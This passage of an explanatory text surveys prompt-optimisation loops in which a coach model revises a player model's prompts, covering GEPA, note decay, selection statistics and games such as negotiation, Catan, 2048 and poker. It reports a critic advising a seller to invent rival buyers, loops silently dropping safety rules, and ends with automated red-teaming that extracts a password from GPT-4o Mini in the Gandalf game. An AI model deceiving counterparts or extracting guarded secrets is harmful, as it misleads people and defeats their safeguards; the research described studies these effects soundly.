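Full rewrites don't always lead to collapse. In one series of GEPA's prompts for PUPA, three successive rewrites raised the score from 82.3 to 91.0, then 94.4, then 94.7, while the prompt grew from a brief instruction to several pages. GEPA tests each rewrite before keeping it, so it would probably have rejected a prompt that had lost most of its lessons.

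*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that slower damage is common where lessons accumulate without such a test. The researchers chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes, and had it build up notes from the correct solutions, updating them after each one. Its accuracy on the same puzzles fell to 54%. When the model wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so the solutions themselves didn't cause the drop.

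Some decline was likely because the puzzles were ones the model had already solved, and a few of those successes may have been lucky. A repeat on 33 puzzles, with ten runs for each condition, is therefore better evidence. Average accuracy was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles, and 38.5% after ten passes.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same stream of puzzles under different rules for updating its notes, to find out which part of the process caused the damage.

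| What the model could do when updating | Accuracy after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw transcripts and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Forbidding rewrites helped, and letting the model delete lessons as well helped more. The gain from hiding the old lessons suggests that a mistaken lesson also distorts the ones written after it. In a separate experiment with a simulated online store, one entry in the notes led the player to keep clicking to the next page of results instead of buying anything. Removing that entry raised the success rate.

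Raw transcripts did best here, but they can't replace lessons indefinitely, because they keep growing and the player has to read them. On AppWorld, ACE with access to correct answers also beat the best form of stored transcript when the player was Qwen3.5-27B (76% against 73%), though it lost when the player was GPT-5.4 Mini (57% against 64%).

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also report that seven published systems, ACE among them, each fell from its peak in at least one setting. This is weaker evidence, since the highest of several noisy measurements is usually followed by a lower one. Four newer models that managed their own notes also peaked and then declined, though Claude Sonnet 5 still finished at 48%, above the 40% it scored without notes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues recommend keeping the original transcripts and summarising them selectively, rather than after every task. A coach that still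 has the transcripts can check a lesson against them, or recover one that a rewrite lost.

### General rules and memorised answers

GEPA's prompt for the final HotpotQA answer includes three questions with their answers, such as what type of company Zipcar was ("car-sharing company"). These questions look like training questions that the coach copied into the prompt. GEPA encourages this by instructing the coach to include all niche facts about the task, in case the player doesn't have them later.

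The Zipcar example teaches the model to give a short answer without extra description, which is a general lesson, but it also reveals the answer if the same question comes up again. The search prompt's advice about parishes and regions is more clearly a rule, because it applies to places the coach has never read about. Still, the coach illustrated it with a query about the population of Madeira in 2011, which probably came from one training question.

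Some specific facts belong in a prompt. A player that uses an email app needs to know which commands the app accepts, and these stay the same from task to task. Likewise, a seller that will face the same buyer again benefits from knowing that this buyer gives in at the fifth message.

One way to find memorised answers is to search the revised prompt for names, numbers and phrases that also appear in the transcripts the coach read. A match may be a harmless example, so the next step is to compare the player's results on the original tasks with its results on slightly altered ones. Zhang, Lin and colleagues did this after building notes from many puzzles of one kind, and found that performance held steady on exact repeats but fell sharply on simple variations.

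For the bicycle seller, the altered games could involve a sofa, a $300 target and a different opening offer. Advice to keep the lowest price private should still help, but an instruction to hold out for $180 would lead the seller to accept far too little. If removing a line from the prompt lowers the score on the old games but not on the altered ones, the line was probably a memorised answer.

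## Choosing which revisions to keep

The bicycle seller's new prompt includes the lesson about hiding its lowest price. The seller wins six games out of ten with this prompt, compared with five with the old one. A loop has to use evidence like this to determine whether to keep the revision, and then which of the remaining prompts to revise next.

### GEPA line by line

Agrawal and colleagues published GEPA's full algorithm. In plain words, it runs as follows:

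```
 1  split the training tasks into a feedback set and a selection set
 2  pool = [starting prompts]; score them on every selection task
 3  while rollouts remain:
 4      parent = a candidate picked from the pool
 5      part   = the next component of the parent, in rotation
 6      batch  = 3 tasks from the feedback set
 7      run the parent on the batch; save transcripts, scores and judge's text
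 8      the coach reads these and rewrites the prompt for that part
 9      child  = the parent with the new prompt in place
10      run the child on the same batch
11      if the child's average on the batch is higher than the parent's:
12          add the child to the pool and record its parent
13          score the child on every selection task
14  return the candidate with the best average on the selection set
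```

Line 1 splits the tasks into a feedback set for the coach and a selection set for choosing the winning candidate. For HotpotQA, these had 150 and 300 questions. The test in line 11 saves rollouts. A child that fails it uses only six, three for the parent and three for the child, while a child that passes requires another 300. The test can't show whether a lesson works on new tasks, because the coach has just read the parent's attempts at the same three tasks. With Qwen3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, the HotpotQA budget was 6,871 rollouts, enough to score at most 21 children in full.

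Most of GEPA's rollouts therefore go to choosing between prompts. Agrawal and colleagues calculate that GEPA reached its best results with only 79 to 737 rollouts on the feedback set, depending on the task. They suggest using smaller selection sets to save more rollouts, but the arithmetic below shows a drawback.

### Picking a parent

The simplest rule for line 4 is greedy selection, which always revises the candidate with the best average. Beam search keeps a fixed number of top scorers and revises each of them. GEPA looks at each selection task separately. Suppose four versions of a player have these win rates against four opponents:

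| Candidate | Opponent 1 | Opponent 2 | Opponent 3 | Opponent 4 | Average | Chance of being GEPA's parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.9** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.525 | 25% |
| B | 0.4 | **0.8** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.500 | 25% |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.6** | **0.6** | 0.600 | 50% |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0% |

Greedy selection takes C every time. A beam of two would keep C and A but lose B, the only candidate that does well against opponent 2. GEPA finds the best score against each opponent (in bold) and lists the candidates that achieve it. It removes any candidate that another dominates, meaning that the other scores at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. It then samples from the rest in proportion to the number of opponents against which each is best, so C is twice as likely to be chosen as A or B. D has the same average as B, but GEPA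 never revises it because C scores higher against every opponent. *AdaGEPA* (2026), which builds on the algorithm, notes that a dropped candidate stays in the pool but cannot be chosen as a parent.

GEPA's rule is narrower than the usual definition of a Pareto front, which includes every candidate that no other dominates. A fifth candidate with win rates of 0.75, 0.75, 0.55 and 0.55 would be on the usual front and would have the highest average, 0.65. But it isn't the best against any single opponent, so GEPA would never pick it as a parent, although GEPA would return it as the final answer if the search stopped there.

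The rule also needs tasks that differ. If every game is against the same opponent, picking the best candidate per opponent is the same as greedy selection. The win rates in the table would also take many games to measure, whereas GEPA normally runs each selection task once. If one candidate gets a lucky win over an opponent that has beaten all the other candidates, GEPA counts it as the best against that opponent and keeps picking it as a parent until another candidate matches that win. In games with a lot of chance, playing each opponent several times is safer.

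Agrawal and colleagues used Qwen3 8B to compare the three rules on HotpotQA, PUPA, IFBench and HoVer. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions about the form of its answer, and HoVer involves finding the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim.

| Parent selection | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | – |
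| Greedy | 58.3 | 30.4 | 45.3 | 85.5 | 6.05 |
| Beam search, four kept | 57.3 | 36.4 | 41.0 | 81.1 | 5.11 |
| GEPA's Pareto rule | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 12.44 |

In the example search tree for greedy selection, the first revision succeeded and the optimiser used the rest of its budget trying to improve on it. With the Pareto rule, the search branched out and found a better candidate in the same number of rollouts.

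Some of the Pareto rule's lead over greedy selection could be luck. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does GEPA Merge Help?*, repeated GEPA with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. With Qwen3 8B, the final HotpotQA score had a standard deviation of 4 points across runs, as large as the Pareto rule's lead on that task. The standard deviations for IFBench and HoVer were 2.2 and 3 points, compared with leads of 8 and 7. The Pareto rule is also ahead on all four tasks, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but 6 points is a rough estimate of it.

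In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the case against greedy selection more directly. They used a common procedure to revise the agents in each of four existing pools, and measured how much the revisions improved on the originals. The highest-scoring agent didn't produce the largest average improvement in any pool. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if each pool had five members, picking one parent at random from each would miss the one with the largest average improvement in all four pools about 41% of the time. A top scorer also has less room to improve.

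### GEPA's merge step

GEPA can also make a child by combining two candidates. Suppose the two-model bicycle seller starts with planner prompt P0 and writer prompt W0. One line of revisions has improved the planner, giving P1 and W0, and another has improved the writer, giving P0 and W1. The merge takes the changed prompt from each line, giving P1 and W1. If both lines have changed the writer, it takes the version from the higher-scoring candidate. The two candidates must share an ancestor that scored no better than either, and neither may descend from the other. At least one component must have changed on one side only, so merging cannot improve a player with a single prompt.

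Merging raised GEPA's average gain over six tasks from 12.19 to 13.33 points with GPT-4.1 Mini, but lowered it from 9.62 to 7.17 with Qwen3 8B, mostly because the IFBench score fell from 38.6 to 28.2. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drop to the timing of the merges. They used the same settings for both models and think merging should wait until the search has produced lines of prompts that are both good and different from each other.

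Zhao and colleagues tested nine settings for when and how to merge prompts, using two models and five sets of tasks. For every model and set of tasks, at least one setting beat the baseline, GEPA without merging. They conclude that merging works if configured well, but the best of nine settings would often beat the baseline by luck. If all nine were only as good as the baseline, the best would still score about 6 points higher on average, assuming independent runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. The largest gain in the experiment was 6.3 points. Zhao and colleagues also found that the winning setting often changed when they repeated the runs. Three settings lost more than 20 points, but the ones they repeated with Qwen3 8B came back to within a few points of the baseline.

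Their measurements of single steps are more useful. With Qwen3 8B, a revision by the coach raised the selection score about ten times as much as a merge did. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the average merge slightly lowered the score. They tried to predict which merges would pass GEPA's test from their text alone, using 16 features such as word overlap and a model's rating of clarity. The predictions were barely better than chance, so the loop has to test each merge.

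### Keeping different kinds of candidate

Another way to keep variety is to use a quality-diversity archive. The designer chooses some features of a candidate and divides their possible values into a grid, and each cell holds the best candidate found with that combination of values. The standard version is MAP-Elites (2015). *DéjàQ* (2026), which uses MAP-Elites to evolve practice questions for training models, describes how it works. The algorithm takes a candidate from the grid, mutates it, and finds the cell that matches the result. The result goes into that cell if the cell is empty or the result scores higher than the candidate already there.

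For the bicycle seller, the grid might have tone (friendly or firm) on one axis and opening price (high or moderate) on the other. A new prompt for a firm seller with a high opening price competes only with the prompt already in that cell. A prompt for a friendly seller therefore stays in the grid even if it wins less often than the prompts for firm sellers, and a later revision may make it the best of all.

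*Diverse Prompts* (2025) sorts prompts by features that include length, number of worked examples and depth of reasoning. Software can count the first two, but judging a feature such as tone requires reading the text. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), a language model writes the mutations, rates each text's quality and assesses the features that determine its place in the grid.

Whether the grid helps depends on its features. If tone doesn't affect the price, half the grid preserves prompts for no reason, and each one uses up part of the budget when the loop picks it as a parent. GEPA's rule doesn't require choosing features, because it keeps any prompt that does best against at least one opponent. But an archive keeps variety even when there is only one opponent. Rainbow Teaming uses an archive to collect different kinds of attack, as a later section describes.

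A grid also needs enough candidates to fill it. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) evaluated 30 candidates per run, which typically filled 15 to 20 cells. With at most two candidates per filled cell on average, many candidates can't have faced any competition for their cell. The archive still stopped the search from repeatedly refining one design.

Discarded candidates can still be useful evidence. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (Yoo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes CoCoEvolve, an optimiser from the data company Snowflake that uses MAP-Elites by default. Its coach can search all earlier candidates. If the current parent fails a task that an ancestor solved, the coach can find the revision that lost the ability and the change that last restored it.

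### Spending fewer games on weak candidates

Giving every candidate the same number of games wastes many of them on prompts that are clearly bad. Statisticians treat the choice of how to divide the games as a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. Each candidate is like a machine with an unknown payout, and each game is like a pull of the lever. Pryzant and colleagues point out that the best-known bandit methods try to keep losses low during testing. In a coaching loop, losses during testing don't matter as long as the loop finds the best prompt. They therefore also tried Successive Rejects, which tests all the candidates, drops the worst, and repeats until enough have been dropped. *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (2024) treats prompt selection the same way, with a fixed limit on the total number of tests.

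A simpler variant drops about half the candidates after each round. With 20 candidates and 1,000 games, equal testing gives each candidate 50 games. A loop could instead give all 20 candidates 12 games each, the best ten another 25, the best five another 50, and the last two another 125. This uses 990 games, and each finalist plays 212. The standard error of the difference between the finalists' win rates is then about 5 percentage points, compared with 10 under equal testing. But the first round could eliminate a good candidate, since one with a true win rate of 60% has about a one-in-six chance of winning fewer than half of its 12 games.

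*Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) compared bandit methods with testing every prompt equally often. The task was to find, among 100 prompts, the best one that met a brevity requirement. With enough tests per prompt, the bandit methods found prompts with more than 80% of the best one's score in one case and more than 90% in the other. Equal testing reached only 20% to 50%.

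### What luck does to the scores

Suppose each game is a coin flip and the coach's revision makes no difference. Parent and child each play three games, so there are 64 equally likely combinations of results. The two win the same number of games in 20 of them. The child wins more games in half of the other 44, so the worthless revision passes the test in 22 of the 64 combinations, or 34% of the time.

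A bigger batch doesn't fix this, because it makes ties rarer. What it does is separate good revisions from bad ones. If the parent's true win rate is 50%, a child's chance of winning more games than its parent is:

| Child's true win rate | Batch of 3 games | Batch of 50 games |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 13% |
| 50% | 34% | 46% |
| 60% | 44% | 82% |

The quality of the revisions that pass the test also depends on how often the coach's revisions are improvements. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had models from Alibaba's Qwen family rewrite their own instructions, and scored every version on 600 held-out tasks. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the version they started from, depending on the model and task. Suppose one revision in five raises the win rate from 50% to 60%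 and the other four lower it to 40%. Then only 30% of the revisions that pass a three-game test are improvements, compared with 61% for a 50-game test.

Choosing the best of many candidates also tends to overstate its win rate. If a loop tests 20 candidates over 50 games each, and every candidate has a 50% chance of winning each game, their measured win rates have a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or 7.1 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best candidate will appear to win about 50 + 1.87 × 7.1, or 63%, of its games. In 50 new games, it should win about half.

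The number of games needed to tell two candidates apart follows from a standard formula. If the test may wrongly report a difference 5% of the time and should detect a real one 80% of the time, then

```
games per candidate ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / d²

d = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1                        the difference in win rate
v = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.49           the two variances added together

7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01 ≈ 384
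```

A slightly more exact calculation gives 388, so distinguishing a 50% win rate from a 60% one takes about 390 games for each candidate, or 780 for the pair. The bicycle seller's record of six wins against five, after ten games each, is almost no evidence that one candidate is better than the other.

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) estimated how much luck alone would contribute in actual runs of GEPA. If nine candidates with no real improvement were tested on 100 HotpotQA questions, the best would typically appear to gain 2.6 points, and one time in twenty it would appear to gain more than 4.6. These gains are smaller than the coin-flip arithmetic suggests, because two prompts for the same model give equally good answers to most of the questions.

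Hu and Tang measured the bias in complete runs, following a plan they had fixed in advance. Each round, a model wrote four rewrites of its instruction, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on held-out tasks when the selection set had 16 tasks, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

They then ran GEPA with a selection set of only 16 tasks. On TREC, which involves sorting questions by type, the gain was 38.8 points on the selection set but 19.2 on held-out tasks. On Banking77, which involves sorting bank customers' queries, the gains were 18.8 and 1.2. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the new prompt scored 6.2 points higher than the original on the selection set but 0.9 points lower on held-out tasks. GEPA's published results aren't inflated in this way, because Agrawal and colleagues reported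 accuracy on separate test questions.

A larger selection set made GEPA's scores more accurate but didn't reliably produce better prompts. With the same budget, GEPA produced 91 candidates when it used 16 selection tasks, but only 9 when it used 256. Searching through more candidates seems to have made up for the noisier selection with the smaller set.

### Reducing the effect of luck

The easiest remedy is to give both candidates the same games, with the same opponents, the same starting positions and the same seed for anything random, such as the buyer's secret limit in the bicycle game. A hard buyer then counts equally against both. In the formula above, *v* becomes *q* − *d*², where *q* is the share of paired games in which the two candidates get different results. If their results differ in one pair out of five, *v* falls from 0.49 to 0.19, and the number of games per candidate falls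 from about 384 to 149. GEPA already does this when it tests parent and child on the same batch. The reduction is smaller in long conversations, because the two games diverge after the first different sentence.

The same prompt can score differently from one run to the next. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) added a test meant to reject prompts that did worse than the original. In three of nine runs on HotpotQA, the original prompt failed that test when the researchers ran it again as a candidate, because one or two results had changed.

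Another remedy is to play new games with the winning revision and use only the new result. In the example with 20 equal candidates, playing 50 new games would bring the estimate down from 63% to about 50%. Retesting the current best prompt is also worthwhile. If its score is partly due to luck, a better revision may look worse and be rejected, an effect Hu and Tang call lock-in. They were unable to show how much real improvement is lost this way.

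A loop can also require stronger evidence before it accepts a revision. *SAGE* (2026) counts only the tasks on which the old and new versions get different results, and keeps the old version unless a significance test favours the new one. This guards against gradual damage, such as the loss of overlapping safety rules studied in *Masked Erosion* (2026). Because the rules overlap, deleting one hardly affects the score, so a loop that keeps any higher-scoring revision will accept such deletions by chance, round after round. A valid test limits the chance of this in each round to a level set in advance. But if a deletion helps the player win more, a larger batch makes it more likely to pass the test.

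Strict tests also reject real improvements. With 16 tasks and the usual 5% threshold, a new prompt has to win at least five tasks that the old one lost, without losing any that the old one won, a gain of 31 points. In Hu and Tang's experiments, loops on TREC that used such a test ended 7.4 and 12.3 points below loops that kept the higher-scoring prompt. Loops that chose a winner on half of the tasks and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points lower on average, a difference that could be chance. Wang and colleagues also found that stricter admission rules can discard useful versions. So a strict test makes most sense when accepting a bad revision would do real harm, or when it is practical to play hundreds of games.

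*Recursive Code Evolution for Task-Oriented Semantic Communications* (2026) accepts a new program only if its advantage holds up across 2,000 resamplings of the test images. It then checks the chosen programs on hidden data. Because results also vary from one search to the next, it runs the entire search ten times for each version of its method.

The last remedy is to test both the starting prompt and the final prompt on a held-out set of tasks, because the gain is the difference between their scores. Hu and Tang did this with 64 tasks, which added a tenth to the compute used by a loop with 16 selection tasks. It removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many of the gains researchers report. Measuring an improvement of a few points would take several hundred tasks.

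An agent's average success rate can also rise even as it stops solving some tasks. Wang and colleagues ran four optimisers, including GEPA, in four settings each, and tested every final agent eight times per task. Each of the 16 agents solved some tasks that the original never had, but no longer solved others that it had. One had a success rate 5.2 points higher than the original's but no longer solved ten tasks that the original had solved at least once. The held-out results are therefore worth reading task by task. But if the seller's owner tries five finalists on the held-out games and keeps the best, those games have been used for selection, so an unbiased estimate of the winner's performance requires new ones.

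## What happened when models coached players of games

The balloon sale described earlier was one of thousands that Fu and colleagues ran. They repeated each set-up 500 times to measure the effect of one round of advice, and 200 times over five rounds to see whether the gains accumulated. The opponent was always GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the critic was always a copy of the model it advised. In the longer runs, the critic read all the player's earlier negotiations and its own past advice.

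Some models couldn't use the advice. Cohere's Command model couldn't bargain well enough to play, and as the seller it turned down $10 and then accepted $8. AI21's Jurassic-2 followed the rules but negotiated the same way after the advice as before. When three other models played the seller, one round of advice raised the average price by $0.77 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, $1.24 for Claude Instant and $1.58 for the stronger Claude 1.3.

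Buying was harder. Claude Instant and GPT-3.5 Turbo barely lowered the price they paid, while Claude 1.3 saved $1.20 and GPT-4 saved $3.

Fu and colleagues also wrote ten general suggestions and gave the seller three of them at random, regardless of what had happened in the previous game. Prices rose by $0.57, $1.59 and $1.49 for the same three models, about as much as with the critic's advice. Much of the critic's effect may therefore have come from giving the seller any sensible advice about bargaining. The critic's advice could also encourage deception. One suggestion was to tell the buyer about other interested buyers, although the game had only one buyer.

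Over five rounds, all four models learned to sell at higher prices for at least one round, but fewer of their negotiations ended in a deal. Failed negotiations have no price and are left out of the average, so a seller that rejects its lowest offers will raise its average price even if no buyer pays more.

Suppose the seller values an unsold balloon at $10. A seller who gets $16 in nine games out of ten gains an average of $5.40 per game, while one who gets $17 in seven games out of ten gains $4.90. A loop that scores only the price would count the move from $16 to $17 as an improvement. GPT-4 had the best combination of price and deal rate.

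### Catan and 2048

In Settlers of Catan, players collect resources to build settlements and cities, and the first to reach ten points wins. A game takes far more decisions than a negotiation, and dice determine who gets which resources. In *Agents of Change*, Belle, Barnes and colleagues (2025) had language models play a two-player version against AlphaBeta, a conventional program that looks two moves ahead.

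In one design, a coach rewrote the player's prompt ten times. It could read the results and its earlier revisions, open files and search the web. After each rewrite, the player played five games on a small map. The prompt that scored highest then played ten new games on the full map. The table gives the average number of points.

| Player's prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
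| State of the game and legal moves only | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Written by people | 3.8 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Rewritten by the coach | 4.4 | 7.2 | 3.7 |

Claude 3.7 almost doubled its score but still lost nine of its ten games. GPT-4o also won one game, and Mistral Large won none. Claude's coach wrote a plan covering where to settle, which resources to favour and how to respond to the opponent. Mistral's coach mostly reacted to the latest games and changed only about 14% of the text at each revision, while the other two coaches changed more than half.

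Ten games are too few to show that GPT-4o's gain of 0.8 points is real. Claude's gain is much larger, but its games lasted an average of 136 turns instead of 81, which gave it more time to collect points. Because the coach could search the web, some of the plan may have come from published strategy advice rather than from lost games.

The second design divided the coaching among several roles. An analyser reviewed each game, a researcher looked up rules and tactics, a strategist proposed plans, and a coder turned them into a program that played the game. An evolver coordinated the others, starting from a blank file. Only 35% to 50% of the programs ran without errors, depending on the model.

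The scores for this design are hard to interpret. It scores 2.7 to 2.8 points in the main results but 4.0 to 6.1 in an appendix. The reported improvements of 34% to 40% match a baseline of 2.0 points, not the 2.34 listed for a player that moves at random. Belle and colleagues conclude that the design struggled to beat the simpler language-model players, so dividing the work among more roles didn't clearly help.

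Code did much better in *Merge and Conquer*, by Bai, Cohen and colleagues (2025). They used 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles on a four-by-four grid and merges equal ones to try to make a 2048 tile. A new tile appears at random after each move.

In the text version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet coached GPT-4o. In each round, GPT-4o played 20 games in parallel with one written strategy, then Claude read the game histories and GPT-4o's reasoning and revised the strategy. Scores showed no clear improvement after 25 rounds, because the trend of 12 points per round was small compared with the variation between rounds, and 99% of the games scored below 5,000. In early trials, Claude had consistently made a 512 tile when it played without a coach, though each game took more than an hour. The coached GPT-4o made one in only 1.5% of its games, so using a stronger player would have helped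 more than 25 rounds of advice did.

In the other version, Claude wrote a Python function that rated positions, and a search program used it to compare possible moves. Claude revised the function after every ten games. Over 30 cycles the average score rose by 473 points per cycle, and 5% of the games reached 2048. The largest jump came at cycle 11, when Claude added a reward for a snake-like ordering of tiles across the rows and a check for whether neighbouring tiles had similar values.

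Bai and colleagues attribute the difference partly to chance, arguing that a fixed written strategy can't adapt to random tiles. But Catan's dice are random too, and Claude's rewritten prompt helped there. The code version also had two advantages that the text version lacked. It looked ahead before each move, and every five cycles it went back to one of its last five functions, favouring those with higher scores. Bai and colleagues added this rollback because the functions in earlier trials had improved and then quickly got worse. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from writing code.

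### Games with hidden information

Poker players don't know each other's cards, so the result of a hand doesn't reliably show how well it was played. A coach that blames every lost hand on the last bet will often be wrong. In *Agent-Pro*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024) therefore had the model write down its beliefs before each move, including how strong its hand was and what it thought the opponents were doing. After a lost hand, the model compared these beliefs with the result and wrote down its lessons as guidelines for its own play and descriptions of the game and its opponents.

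The loop replayed the same hand with the new lessons, kept them only if the score improved, and discarded the hand after three failed attempts. It then tested the new prompt on fresh deals. It played each deal 16 times, rotating the cards and the seating order among the four players, which removed most of the advantage of being dealt good cards.

The learning phase used 167 hands of limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The test used 100 new deals, for a total of 1,600 games. The opponents were GPT-3.5 and two programs trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the average chips won or lost.

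| Player | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | −1.1 | 1.4 | −2.2 |
| With written beliefs | −0.1 | 2.7 | −1.8 |
| With written beliefs and lessons | 1.2 | 4.3 | −1.4 |

About half of each model's gain came from writing down beliefs, before it had learned anything from its losses. The beliefs also helped the coach. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues removed them and had the model reflect on the moves alone, it wrote vague, wordy instructions. With a version of Reflexion, GPT-4 finished with 1.2 chips, slightly fewer than the plain model.

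A human player won 5.7 chips against the same three opponents. The test used new cards but the same opponents as the learning phase, and the lessons included notes on each opponent's style. Some of the gain might therefore disappear against different opponents.

*Strategist* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2024) used the Game of Pure Strategy, in which two players bid cards for prizes at the same time, and Avalon, a discussion game in which a hidden minority tries to make the majority's missions fail. The coach revised two kinds of strategy. For moves, it wrote a Python function that estimated each player's chance of winning. For discussion, it wrote a list of questions that the player had to answer before speaking, such as who it suspected.

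The loop gave the coach the positions where the function's estimate differed most from the result of looking ahead, rather than whole transcripts. The coach proposed changes, and a queue recorded how much each one helped. A change that improved one strategy could then be tried on another.

In the human test, one person joined five Strategist players in each game of Avalon. Over 30 games, the people won 37% of the time and the Strategist players 33%, with standard errors of 9 and 6 percentage points. This is too little data to say which was better. The people rated Strategist above humans at concealing its role and below them at reasoning and cooperation.

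Light and colleagues also compared the method with reinforcement learning, using an equal number of practice games. After 160 games of Avalon, Strategist's strategies won 38% of test games compared with 30% for an AlphaGo-style learner, and 44% compared with 33% for DeepRole, a system designed for this kind of game. Reinforcement learning normally gets far more practice than that, so the result is better evidence of how well each method learns from few games than of the best play either can reach.

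### When the opponent also learns

If the opponent has a coach too, it will adapt to whatever the player has just learned. An invented form of poker has three styles of play, and each beats one of the others. A bluffer beats a cautious player by betting on weak hands, because the cautious player folds. A caller beats the bluffer because it rarely folds. The cautious player beats the caller because it bets only on strong hands and the caller keeps paying to see them. The table gives the share of games that the style on the left wins.

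| | Against a bluffer | Against a cautious player | Against a caller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffer | 50% | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Cautious | 30% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Caller | 70% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose a cautious player faces a bluffer and wins 30% of its games. Its coach reads the transcripts, finds that it folds too often, and turns it into a caller, which wins 70%. The opponent's coach responds by making the opponent cautious, and the player drops back to 30%. The player's coach then has it bluff, which returns it to 70%. When the opponent becomes a caller, the player has to become cautious again.

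Each of the three diagnoses was correct, and each revision raised the player's win rate from 30% to 70%, but the player has returned to the style it started with. The styles form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a revision that helps against the latest opponent can hurt against an earlier one. For example, switching from caller to bluffer raises the win rate against a cautious player from 30% to 70% but lowers it against a bluffer from 70% to 50%.

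The usual remedy is to keep an archive of past opponents and test each candidate against all of them. In this example every style averages 50%, so none of the switches would count as an improvement. If the coach found a mixed style that won 55% of its games against each of the three, a loop that tests against the archive would keep it, whereas one that tests only against a caller would reject it in favour of the cautious style, which wins 70%.

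An archive can still give misleading results if it contains many copies of one opponent. In an archive of eight cautious players, one bluffer and one caller, the bluffing style averages 64% and beats the mixed style. Testing against every past opponent also takes more games as the archive grows, and it can't prepare a player for a style that nobody has tried.

To test the value of varied opponents, Light and colleagues had the same coach improve strategies using a model's criticism, games against one fixed opponent, or games against four opponents drawn from the strategies found so far. In Avalon discussions, the resulting scores were 0.37, 0.62 and 0.88 respectively. The paper labels these as win rates, but elsewhere it gives the same 0.88 as a gain on a rating scale. The order was the same in the card game, though the margins of error overlapped heavily.

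### Evolving both sides

*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) builds archives into the search. In self-play, a player learns from games against itself, its earlier versions or opponents that develop alongside it. Here the coach is a language model that writes the players as programs. It receives the code of a player and its opponent and the score of their games, but not the transcripts that other coaches read. It then writes a new player for one side, and does the same for the other side.

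The simplest version, called vanilla, keeps one program per side. A second version keeps an archive of every program that seems new, however badly it plays. A third, quality-diversity self-play, also adds new programs to an archive, but a program that resembles an existing one must beat it to replace it. This is like the MAP-Elites grid described earlier, except that nobody has to choose the features. Software converts each program into a list of numbers to find the most similar programs in the archive, and the language model judges whether the program is different from them. The baseline, called "open-loop", gives the model the previous program without a score and asks for another.

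The first test was a chase between a fast pursuer that turns slowly and a slower evader that can turn at will. GPT-4o wrote 250 programs for each side in each version. Because both sides were changing, a 50% win rate between them could mean that both had improved or that neither had. Dharna and colleagues therefore measured all the programs against one shared pool, which contained human-written players plus the three best programs and 15 random ones from each experiment.

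The quality-diversity version combined strength and variety best. Its programs ranged from simple rules to tree search and methods that predict where the opponent will go next. But the differences between the best players from each version weren't statistically significant, and even the open-loop version produced good pursuers. Dharna and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had already learned many ways to control a chase from textbooks and public code. The experiments measured strength and variety, so they give only indirect evidence about whether an archive prevents cycling.

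The second test was red-teaming with a game called Gandalf, in which the attacker tries to get a secret password from the target, GPT-4o Mini. The attacker wins only by producing the password exactly, so no judge has to interpret the target's replies. The game has seven levels of defence. Levels 1 and 2 offer little protection, levels 3 and 4 check the target's replies, levels 5 and 6 check incoming messages, and level 7 combines the checks from levels 3 to 6.

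Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 300 attack programs in each version, and each program made ten attempts at every level. The coach received the first level at which its current attackers failed, and their average scores. The table gives the median attack success rate across four runs, as a share of attempts.

| Version | Levels 1–2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
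| Quality-diversity | 100% | 70% | 70% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Novelty only | 100% | 25% | 80% | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Vanilla | 100% | 70% | 60% | 95% | 60% | 0% |
| Open-loop | 100% | 15% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Feedback made a large difference, unlike in the chase. Without it, the model found nothing that worked at levels 5 and 6. How much the archive helped is less clear, because the vanilla version did nearly as well as quality-diversity at most levels, and with only four runs and ten attempts per attacker, luck could have had a large effect on the results.

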